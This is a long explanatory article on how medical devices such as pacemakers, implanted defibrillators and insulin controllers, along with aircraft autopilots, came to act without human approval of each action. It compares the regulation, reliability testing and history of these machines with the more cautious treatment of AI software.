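# Why societies let some medical machines act unattended but hesitate over AI

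## What it means for a machine to act unattended

Some medical machines act on patients without anyone approving each action. Pacemakers time heartbeats, implanted defibrillators deliver shocks, and automated insulin pumps adjust doses overnight. Most medical software built on artificial intelligence (AI) is allowed only to give a clinician information or advice, and the clinician decides. The boundary between acting and advising has developed device by device since the late 1950s, and it does not neatly separate older machines from AI.

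Medical machines vary in how much they do unattended. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and delivers an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, even if the patient is asleep and the cardiologist is at home. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein at the rate a nurse has entered, and it keeps running while the nurse looks after someone else. AI software that reads scans may mark a suspected tumour within seconds, but a radiologist usually has to look at the scan and agree before the finding affects treatment.

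The defibrillator and the pump have unattended autonomy, which is permission to carry out a consequential action without a person approving that particular action. This permission depends on rules as much as engineering, so one hospital can let a program act unattended while another requires approval for the same program.

### Four questions inside one word

People use "autonomy" to refer to at least four things: who sets the goal, who decides each action, who can stop the machine, and who reviews what it did. A machine is often autonomous in some of these senses but not others.

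When a hospital uses an infusion pump, a doctor chooses the drug and the dose, a nurse enters the rate, and the pump delivers the drug at that rate. The pump runs unattended but decides almost nothing. (A machine "decides" here only in the sense that its program computes which action follows from its measurements.) An insulin controller decides more. *Product Classification*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database, describes such a controller as a device that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and other inputs and commands a connected pump to deliver them. The patient and the clinic set the goal, and the software decides the doses. An aircraft autopilot also makes small control decisions continuously, but usually with pilots in their seats who chose the course and can disconnect it at any moment.

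Surgical staplers give a smaller example of the same split. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*, a review of surgical technology, compares two powered models. One fires whenever the surgeon activates it. The other measures the thickness of the tissue and does not fire if the tissue is too thick or too thin. The surgeon sets the goal in both cases, but only the second stapler helps determine whether it fires.

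The power to stop a machine comes in degrees, and a US billing rule spells them out. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, explain how the American Medical Association sorted AI services for the codes that US doctors use to bill insurers. "Assistive" software detects something and "augmentative" software measures it, and both need a physician's interpretation. "Autonomous" software draws the clinical conclusion itself, at one of three levels:

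- It offers options, and a clinician must act to carry any of them out.
- It starts the action and alerts a clinician, who has a chance to override it.
- It starts the action, and a clinician who objects must take the initiative to intervene.

An override is useful only if someone has time to use it. A defibrillator acts within seconds on a patient who may be unconscious, so the practical chance to veto a shock comes earlier, when the clinic programs the device.

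Review afterwards settles who is responsible for a mistake. A physician's essay, *AI in medicine vs aviation* (KevinMD, 2026), argues that responsibility stays clear when a plane lands itself but becomes less clear in medicine as machines gain autonomy. This oversimplifies aviation, where crews, airlines and manufacturers have fought over blame after crashes. The claim about medicine is harder to dismiss, because if software misses a cancer after being trained on too few patients from one group, the clinician, the hospital and the developer can blame one another.

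Others have also found a single label too coarse. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 as dividing a medical machine's autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want records to state who started a task, who approved an escalation, who performed a rescue and who remained accountable.

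### Open and closed loops

Engineers call control "open-loop" when a machine carries out a preset order without measuring the result. An ordinary infusion pump works this way. It may sound an alarm if a tube is blocked, but it does not check whether the patient's blood pressure or pain has changed, so it keeps the same rate whether the patient is recovering or getting worse.

In closed-loop control, a machine measures the result of each action and uses it to adjust the next. An insulin controller receives a glucose reading from a sensor, estimates where glucose is heading, commands a dose, and then takes another reading, which reflects the earlier doses. A defibrillator also works this way, checking the rhythm after a shock before delivering another.

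According to its FDA (2025) clearance documents, the Omnipod 5, a wearable insulin pump, has both a manual mode, which runs open loop with the algorithm off, and an automated mode, in which the algorithm controls insulin delivery using recent glucose readings. The documents describe the system as a "hybrid" closed loop.

Closing the loop changes the sources of danger. An open-loop pump gives the wrong dose when a person enters a wrong order or the patient's condition changes. A closed-loop machine can correct for some of these problems, but it depends on its sensor, and a false reading leads to a wrong dose without a person judging the reading first.

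### Two kinds of error

Any machine that detects a condition can miss a real case or report one that isn't there. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the machine flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears.

Suppose software screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have an eye disease, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent each. It flags 90 of the people who are ill and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who are well, so half of its 180 alarms are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same software would find 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 healthy people, so only one alarm in twelve would be right. A larger share of alarms is false when a disease is rarer, which is one reason why a test that performs well in a specialist clinic can perform worse in general screening.

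Designers can usually reduce either false alarms or missed cases, while increasing the other, by moving the threshold at which the machine raises an alarm. The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If a radiologist checks every alarm, a false one wastes a few minutes. A defibrillator that acts on a false alarm gives a painful shock to someone who did not need it, but if it misses a rhythm that needs a shock, the patient may die.

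ChestLink, a European program, writes reports only on chest X-rays that it classes as normal, so the main risk is that it will class an abnormal film as normal. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 radiology article that is otherwise sceptical of full autonomy, gives ChestLink's sensitivity as 99.9 per cent, which means it misses about one in every thousand abnormal films. Sensitivity alone cannot show whether such a program is useful, because software that called every film abnormal would score 100 per cent without saving anyone any work.

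### What a US regulator authorises

Since 1976 US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. According to the FDA, 47 per cent of devices fall into Class I, which includes elastic bandages, and 43 per cent into Class II, which includes powered wheelchairs. The remaining 10 per cent, including implanted pacemakers, fall into Class III. These devices usually sustain life, go inside the body or pose an unreasonable risk of harm.

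Three routes lead to market:

- **510(k) clearance** requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. Only a small percentage of these applications need clinical data.
- **De Novo authorisation** serves low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. A device that passes can then act as the predicate for later ones.
- **Premarket approval** is the strictest route and the normal one for Class III. The maker must submit valid scientific evidence, including human trials, that the device is safe and effective.

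According to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, a new type of device automatically goes into Class III, the highest class, whatever its risk. The De Novo route exists partly to move less dangerous ones to a lower class.

Insulin controllers took that path. In December 2019 the FDA placed the first one in Class II, subject to "special controls", which are requirements written for that kind of device. Six years later it gave the Omnipod 5 algorithm a 510(k) clearance under the same regulation. Software that only recommends insulin adjustments is also in Class II, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*, a reprint of the federal rule. So a program that doses a sleeping patient and a program that advises a doctor share a class, although their special controls may differ. The class reflects how much regulation a device needs to be reasonably safe, and is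 a poor guide to how much the device does alone.

Regulators also authorise each device for an intended use, which covers its purpose, patients and setting. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. Adding "for making incisions in the cornea" to the label narrows that use and can affect the classification. Similarly, software authorised to find diabetic eye disease is not authorised to report glaucoma from the same photograph, even if it could do so well.

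### The FDA's account of autonomy in 2026

*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), an August presentation from the FDA's device centre, defines autonomous devices as those that perform certain tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". Its examples are insulin pumps that adjust delivery, implanted cardiac devices that correct abnormal rhythms, AI imaging systems that help to identify abnormalities, and surgical robots with autonomous assistance features. This definition covers more than machines that act unattended, since an imaging system that helps a doctor to find an abnormality may take no action.

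Agler treats autonomy as a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy. Her examples include AI that interprets ultrasound images and heart traces, automated access to blood vessels, closed-loop ventilators and anaesthesia, automatic insulin delivery, and individual tasks in robotic surgery. She sees autonomy as a way to make care more consistent, relieve tired staff and help in emergencies such as a pandemic, when closed-loop ventilation could let each caregiver manage more patients.

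She lists six risks. A machine may act on an error before anyone can stop it. The patient may be harmed, for example by a misdiagnosis or the wrong dose of a drug. The system may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a changing condition. Users may reject sound recommendations. They may also accept wrong ones, a tendency known as automation bias. People who are less involved with a device may lose track of what it or the patient is doing.

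Moving a machine from advice to action reduces the risks of automation bias and lost awareness, which matter most when a person is still supposed to be supervising, but it increases the risk from errors that nobody can interrupt. Agler warns makers that adding autonomy to a Class II device may also change its regulatory route by requiring premarket approval.

Some clinical decision support software, which informs a clinician's decision but does not make it, is exempt from device regulation. Agler gives four conditions for this exemption. The software must not process medical images or physiological signals, it must work with medical information, it must make its recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for them. Software that fails any of these conditions counts as a device, so an AI program that reads scans is a device even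 if a radiologist confirms every result.

### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have tried to divide the spectrum into numbered levels, often using self-driving cars as the model. In 2020, Bitterman and colleagues proposed five levels for medical AI: data presentation, decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system's level depends on who monitors and responds to events, whether a human backup is available, and how narrow the medical field and patient population are. In *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022), Verdicchio and Perin discuss this scale critically and argue that humans must keep meaningful control and that medicine should neither aim for full automation nor use it.

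*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. At level 0, a model explains what an MRI scan is. At level 1, it extracts a medication list from a discharge note, and at level 2, it advises whether an MRI is appropriate for a patient. At level 3, the highest, it drafts the order and queues it for a clinician to sign. The scale therefore has no level for a machine that acts unattended, as an insulin controller does.

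The 2020 scale does reach that far, but it uses one number for both how independently a system works and how widely. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, at full automation. Yet the top level of the 2020 scale describes a system that could work alone in any medical setting, and IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of photograph. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, write that no current medical agent fully reaches the highest of their own three levels, which requires carrying out a whole workflow from checking the image to scheduling follow-up. The four questions avoid this problem because they apply to one task at a time.

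### Exceptions on both sides

Societies tend to let older medical machines act unattended and to hesitate over AI, but there are exceptions on both sides. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* distinguishes older autonomous devices such as insulin pumps, which follow relatively simple predefined rules, from autonomous AI, which uses complex models learned from data. It also names two AI products that regulators have allowed to work alone, ChestLink in Europe and LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) in the United States. Among the older machines, the infusion pump acts unattended but only on orders, and a sedation machine that won US approval later disappeared from the market.

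| Machine | Who sets the goal | Who decides each action | Who can stop it | Who reviews it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in cruise | Pilots | Machine, within the pilots' settings | Pilots, at any moment | Airline; investigators after an accident |
| Automatic landing | Pilots | Machine | Pilots, if time allows | Airline; investigators after an accident |
| Pacemaker | Cardiologist | Machine, beat by beat | Clinic, by reprogramming | Clinic, from stored data |
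| Implanted defibrillator | Cardiologist | Machine, within seconds | Clinic, mostly in advance | Clinic, from stored recordings |
| Infusion pump | Prescriber | Prescriber and nurse | Nurse | Nurse and prescriber |
| Automated sedation | Clinical team | Machine, within the team's limits | Clinical team in the room | Clinical team |
| Computer reader of cervical slides | Laboratory | Software sorts; a person usually decides | Laboratory staff | Laboratory quality checks |
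| Computer reader of heart traces | Clinician | Software proposes; clinician decides | Clinician | Clinician |
| Mammogram or scan software with confirmation | Radiologist | Software marks; radiologist decides | Radiologist | Hospital audit |
| Insulin controller | Patient and clinic | Software | Patient, by switching modes | Patient and clinic |
| LumineticsCore (eye disease) | Clinic that orders the test | Software | Clinic, by referring the patient anyway | Eye specialist, chiefly for positive results |
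| ChestLink (chest X-rays) | Hospital | Software for normal films; radiologist for the rest | Hospital | Hospital audit |
| Language model that renews prescriptions or adjusts doses | Developer, clinicians and regulator | Model, where the rules permit | Clinician or pharmacist | Clinicians, from records |

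## Autopilots and automatic landing, 1914 to 2026

Autopilots are more than forty years older than implanted pacemakers. Aviation regulators have spent much of the autopilot's history working out how to judge a machine whose failure could kill everyone on board. Their methods are among the strictest for any machine that acts unattended.

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry gave the first public display of an autopilot at an air safety competition near Paris on 18 June 1914. ESC's *Celebrating 100 Years of Autopilot* describes Sperry flying past the crowd with his hands in the air while his mechanic, Emil Cachin, walked out onto the wing. According to HistoryNet, 57 aircraft competed and only Sperry's had a gyroscopic stabiliser.

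A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation when the aircraft around it tilts. Sperry's device measured the angle between the gyroscope and the aircraft, and moved the control surfaces until the aircraft was level again. This was closed-loop control. Cachin's walk tested it because his weight tipped the wing and the stabiliser had to correct the tilt.

Early autopilots held an aircraft steady and left the landing to the pilot. Wiley Post used one to fly solo around the world in 1933. In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic, from take-off to landing, without anyone touching the flight controls. Airlines wanted automatic landing because fog kept closing their airports. Britain set up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945, and on 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers, at Heathrow. Crews first used the system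 in good visibility, where they could watch it work, and regulators extended its use to thick fog in stages until the early 1970s.

### What the system measures and controls

The airport transmits two radio beams, one marking the centreline of the runway and the other a descent path, usually at three degrees. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it has strayed from each beam. Computers move the control surfaces to bring it back, while an automatic throttle holds the speed.

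The descent beam is unreliable close to the ground, so for the last few metres the system uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface. At about 15 metres it starts the flare, gently raising the nose to soften the touchdown. In the simplest kind of flare, the system aims to keep the rate of descent proportional to the height.

An airliner approaching at 140 knots descends at about 3.8 metres per second. If the computers set the descent rate by dividing the height by four seconds, the rate is 3.75 metres per second at 15 metres and half that at 7.5 metres. An aircraft that followed this rule exactly would never reach the ground, so designers aim for a point slightly below the runway. The system also lines the nose up with the runway in a crosswind and closes the throttles. On many aircraft it steers along the centreline after touchdown.

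An engineer can write down in advance what the aircraft should do at each height, and a pilot can see whether it does. Automatic landing is therefore highly legible, meaning a competent person can see what the machine will do and why.

### Surviving one failure

If a computer fails ten metres above a foggy runway, the pilot has almost no time to take over. Two computers can check each other, but when their outputs differ, there is no immediate way to tell which is wrong. The system usually disconnects both and returns control to the pilot, a design engineers call "fail-passive".

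The Trident's automatic landing system had three channels. If one channel's output differed from the other two, the system followed those two and continued the landing. This design is called "fail-operational". Other aircraft achieve the same result with two pairs of computers, and each pair shuts itself down if its two computers' outputs differ.

Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 hours on average, and the critical part of a landing lasts 30 seconds. A given channel will fail during that time about once in 120,000 landings. Two of the three will fail about once in five billion landings, as long as one failure does not make another more likely.

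### The one-in-a-billion rule

Britain's regulator at the time, the Air Registration Board, set a target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. This was a lower rate than human pilots had achieved. Regulators later extended the approach to the other systems on large aircraft. Under US and European rules, a failure that would be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

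The limit of one per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure comes from accident records. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

### Why testing alone is not enough

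Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn = −ln(0.05), or about 3. So after n hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

To show a failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 340,000 years to log those hours, and a thousand aircraft would take about 340 years. Strictly, the count would start again whenever anyone changed the software.

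In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long engineers would wait, on average, to see the first failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. The wait would be more than a million years if they tested one copy, and still 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

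Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program to project how its failure rate would fall as engineers found and fixed bugs. The first six fixes had brought the rate below one input in 1,000. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.

Redundancy helps less with software than with hardware. Separate computers wear out at different times, but identical programs make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Developers can instead have separate teams write different versions and take a majority vote of the outputs. For three versions that run once a second and each err once in a million runs, Butler and Finelli put the chance of a system failure at about one in 100 million per hour if the errors are independent. If they are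 not, the chance could be as high as one in 100 per hour.

Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Programmers working separately can still get the same difficult case wrong.

Testing is much more informative for machines that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program handling one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Diagnostic AI is closer to this case than to an autopilot, because developers can run it quickly on stored images and medicine tolerates error rates far higher than one in a billion. By the same 3/n rule, software that reads 3,000 abnormal chest X-rays without missing one probably misses fewer than one in 1,000, if the X-rays resemble those it will read in use.

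### Judging how engineers write the software

Because testing cannot establish whether aircraft software is safe enough, regulators also judge its design and the process used to develop it. The main standard is DO-178, which the US industry body RTCA first published in the early 1980s and revised as DO-178C in 2011. Engineers classify the worst effect a failure could have, and that classification determines how much checking the software needs.

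| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | One in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | One in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | One in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

At level A, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and each piece of code back to a requirement. People who did not write the software must check much of the work. Tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program disconnects the autopilot when two channels disagree and the aircraft is above 30 metres, the tests must show that the result changes when only the disagreement changes and when only the height crosses 30 metres.

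None of this work produces a failure probability for the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as defect counts because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood similarly argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only claims of relatively modest reliability have scientific support.

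Regulators in effect accept a disciplined process in place of a measurement that nobody can make. Butler and Finelli called this "a terrible bind", because engineers must either relax the target or give up on proving by experiment that they have met it. Engineers can ease the problem by keeping the machine simple. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend systems with few interacting components, whose failures engineers can model easily.

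### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes exposed a weakness in this regime. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots, but only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up.

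Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times.

The rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this design. But Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading set off several other warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise. During development, Boeing had also increased the maximum stabiliser movement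 per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing had told pilots almost nothing about MCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots of older 737s could move to the MAX after a short computer course. Boeing described the system to airlines only after the first crash. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

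The pilots were on board and had the authority to override MCAS, but the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The mistakes were in the system's requirements and in Boeing's assumptions about pilots, not in the code. The software did what its requirements specified, and DO-178 is mainly a check that code meets its requirements.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. The FAA also required pilots to train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

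### What regulators still refuse

Airliners that can land automatically still have pilots, who decide when to use the system, watch it and remain responsible for the flight. European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

Manufacturers have proposed relaxing this rule during cruise, when the autopilot does most of the flying. One pilot would stay at the controls for two hours or more while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, which used interviews, a survey and experiments in Airbus simulators. In its final report, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, identified several jobs that a second pilot does and that no available system does as well:

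- **Noticing a collapse.** A simulation study suggested that a fellow pilot notices after 90 seconds on average. Cameras and heart monitors are less accurate, especially when a pilot is only partly incapacitated.
- **Taking over.** A pilot's thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. In one experiment most participants found it hard to keep to the recovery period before the woken pilot rejoined the work.
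- **Catching errors.** The researchers found no adequate substitute for two pilots checking each other's work.

A pilot flying alone also could not leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots need to do every two hours or so.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this and decided that the benefits of new cockpit technology must first be proven in normal two-pilot flights. The study did not show that one-pilot cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some proposed systems, and one simulator experiment had few participants. But the manufacturers had to make the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the change would be acceptably safe, so missing evidence counted against them.

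Pilots have campaigned against smaller crews. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, cites the 737 MAX as a warning that commercial pressure can undermine certification. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the International Transport Workers' Federation says it has brought cabin crew, engineers and other aviation workers into the campaign. Pilots' jobs are at stake as well as passengers' safety, but the problems that Rutten and colleagues found would exist even if no union had objected.

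The FAA has also recently tightened its rules on flying alone. In September 2026 it withdrew permission for single pilots to fly some Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The decision may not be final, because a month later the head of the FAA supported looking for another route to approval (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

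### Emergency landing without a pilot

Many small aircraft fly with one pilot, and if the pilot collapses, there may be nobody else on board who can land. In May 2020 the FAA certified Garmin Autoland for this emergency. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

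An emergency system that lands an aircraft when the pilot cannot acts with less human supervision than automatic landing on an airliner, where the crew has chosen the runway and is watching. Regulators could accept the emergency system more easily because, without it, the aircraft may have nobody able to fly it.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland handled its first real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the system started automatically, flew to an airport near Denver and landed safely. Both pilots on board were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, although the system automatically broadcast to air traffic controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. Their company said they left the system on because they faced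 cloud, ice and mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored it and were ready to take over.

So the system has landed an aircraft in a real emergency, but not yet in the kind Garmin designed it for. In October 2026 this was still the only recorded activation outside tests, although more than 2,500 aircraft had the system (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is weak statistical evidence, because a system that failed in 95 per cent of emergencies would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in the first. The case for Autoland still rests mainly on its design and on test flights. Regulators have continued to approve it, and the FAA and EASA both cleared it for another aircraft in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

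### Rules for machine learning

Machine learning does not fit the DO-178 process well. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to a requirement, but a neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a system. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, adds that a machine-learning system's behaviour cannot be separated from its training data.

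The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Learned AI resembles what medical regulators call a locked algorithm, which gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. Learning AI is harder to approve because its performance may deteriorate after certification. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and apply existing safety rules where they work. It insists that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for it moves to the system's designer, and the AI is never accountable.

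EASA has gone further in drafting specific rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under human oversight. Aviacionaldia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal will apply these general standards to particular areas of aviation. Public comments on the first closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

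In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The guidance is an early step, as EASA's published timeline puts fully autonomous airliners at around 2050, while the FAA gives no dates (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*).

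## Pacemakers and defibrillators, 1958 to 2026

Surgeons implanted the first pacemaker in 1958, seven years before an airliner first landed automatically with paying passengers. Airlines kept a crew on board to watch the automatic landing system, but people with pacemakers live at home without anyone watching each pulse.

The first patient, Arne Larsson, was a 43-year-old Swedish engineer whose heart kept stopping. He collapsed 20 to 30 times a day. According to *History of cardiac pacemaker therapy in Germany*, the surgeon Åke Senning and the inventor Rune Elmqvist had misgivings about an implant, but Larsson's desperate wife pressed them into trying one. Senning operated in Stockholm on 8 October. *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8* describes the device as a transistor circuit with two batteries, which a coil outside the body recharged through the skin for 12 hours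 a week.

The device failed within a day. The German history says its replacement lasted eight days, while *Trends in Cardiac Pacemaker Batteries* says about six weeks. Larsson then went without a pacemaker until 1961. He used 22 pulse generators in all and died of cancer in 2001, aged 86. The manufacturer never applied for a patent because it expected few sales.

### From fixed-rate to demand pacing

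Early pacemakers sent pulses at a fixed rate, whatever the heart was doing. This open-loop design suited patients whose hearts never beat fast enough unaided. In other patients the natural rhythm came and went, and the pacemaker competed with it. A pulse that arrives while the heart muscle is recovering from a beat can occasionally trigger ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping blood and kills within minutes.

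In the 1960s engineers developed demand pacemakers, which sense the heart's own electrical signal and send a pulse only when a beat is late. If a doctor sets the lower limit at 60 beats a minute, the device starts a one-second timer after each beat and sends a pulse if the timer runs out before the next beat.

If a natural beat arrives at 700 milliseconds, the device sends nothing and restarts the timer. The next pulse is due 1,700 milliseconds after the original beat, unless another natural beat comes first. A heart beating unaided at 80 beats a minute, or once every 750 milliseconds, always resets the timer before a pulse is due, so the device never sends one.

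A pacemaker ignores signals for a short period after each beat, typically about a quarter of a second, because the heart's electrical recovery can look like another beat. Electrical interference can also look like a heartbeat, and a pacemaker that counted it as one would withhold pulses even from a heart that had stopped. Because a missing pulse may be fatal and an unnecessary one is usually harmless, many models switch to fixed-rate pacing when they detect continuous interference.

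Later pacemakers also adjust their rate to the body's needs, for example by pacing faster when a motion sensor detects exercise. One type responds to electrical measurements inside the heart. The BIOSync CLS trial tested it in 127 people who fainted repeatedly. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pacing cut the share who fainted again within two years from 68 to 22 per cent.

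### How a defibrillator decides

A pacemaker only has to detect a late beat, but an implanted defibrillator has the harder task of determining whether a fast rhythm is dangerous. A healthy person's heart may beat 170 times a minute on a steep climb. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, can have the same rate and may turn into fibrillation.

The device measures the interval between beats and compares it with rate zones that the clinic has set. A zone that starts at 188 beats a minute, for instance, covers intervals of about 320 milliseconds or less. The device then counts how many recent intervals fall in the zone. One common setting requires 18 of the last 24, and a more cautious one requires 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. The fast beats need not be consecutive, because the signal during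 fibrillation is erratic and the device may miss some of them.

Further tests look for signs that a fast rhythm is harmless:

- **Timing.** If the upper chambers are beating faster than the lower ones, the rhythm probably started in the upper chambers and is less likely to be immediately dangerous.
- **Shape.** The device compares the electrical signal of each beat with a stored example of the patient's normal beat.
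- **Onset and regularity.** Exercise raises the heart rate gradually, while ventricular tachycardia usually starts suddenly. Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers, makes the beats irregular.

These tests can fail. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a patient with atrial fibrillation whose device misclassified the upper and lower chambers as beating independently and delivered a shock. The clinic had set the treatment zone to start at about 162 beats a minute because of the patient's earlier ventricular tachycardia at that rate.

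When the tests indicate ventricular tachycardia, the device usually tries pacing first. In many patients this rhythm is an electrical wave circling a scar. Pulses slightly faster than the rhythm can reach the tissue ahead of the wave and block it. For a rhythm with 300 milliseconds between beats, a typical burst is eight pulses 264 milliseconds apart. The burst lasts about two seconds and is usually painless. AbuBaha and colleagues cite PainFREE Rx II, a trial of 634 patients in which such bursts ended about 70 per cent of fast episodes without a shock and without making patients faint more often.

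If pacing fails or the rhythm is fibrillation, the device charges a capacitor for several seconds and then delivers a shock. It repeats the shock if the rhythm persists.

### Opposition to the implanted defibrillator

Michel Mirowski, a Polish-born cardiologist, had the idea for the implantable defibrillator after his former chief, Harry Heller, died of ventricular tachycardia in 1966. He and his colleague Morton Mower began work in Baltimore in July 1969, and a month later they tested a prototype, made from a broken defibrillator paddle, on a dog. *The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a history of the device, says that their paper was rejected more than once before it was published and that they struggled to find funding.

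Their most prominent critic was Bernard Lown, who had introduced the direct-current external defibrillator in 1962. *Implanted standby defibrillators* (Lown and Axelrod, 1972) called the implant an "imperfect solution in search of a plausible and practical application". *Michel Mirowski and the beginning of a new era* (Klein and Nisam, 2015) recounts Lown's objections. He doubted that the device could recognise fibrillation, or would still work after a long wait, and he feared that its shocks would damage the heart. He also had ethical qualms about testing it, because doctors would have to induce fibrillation. And because nobody could identify the people who would need it, a large group would carry the burden of an implant to save very few.

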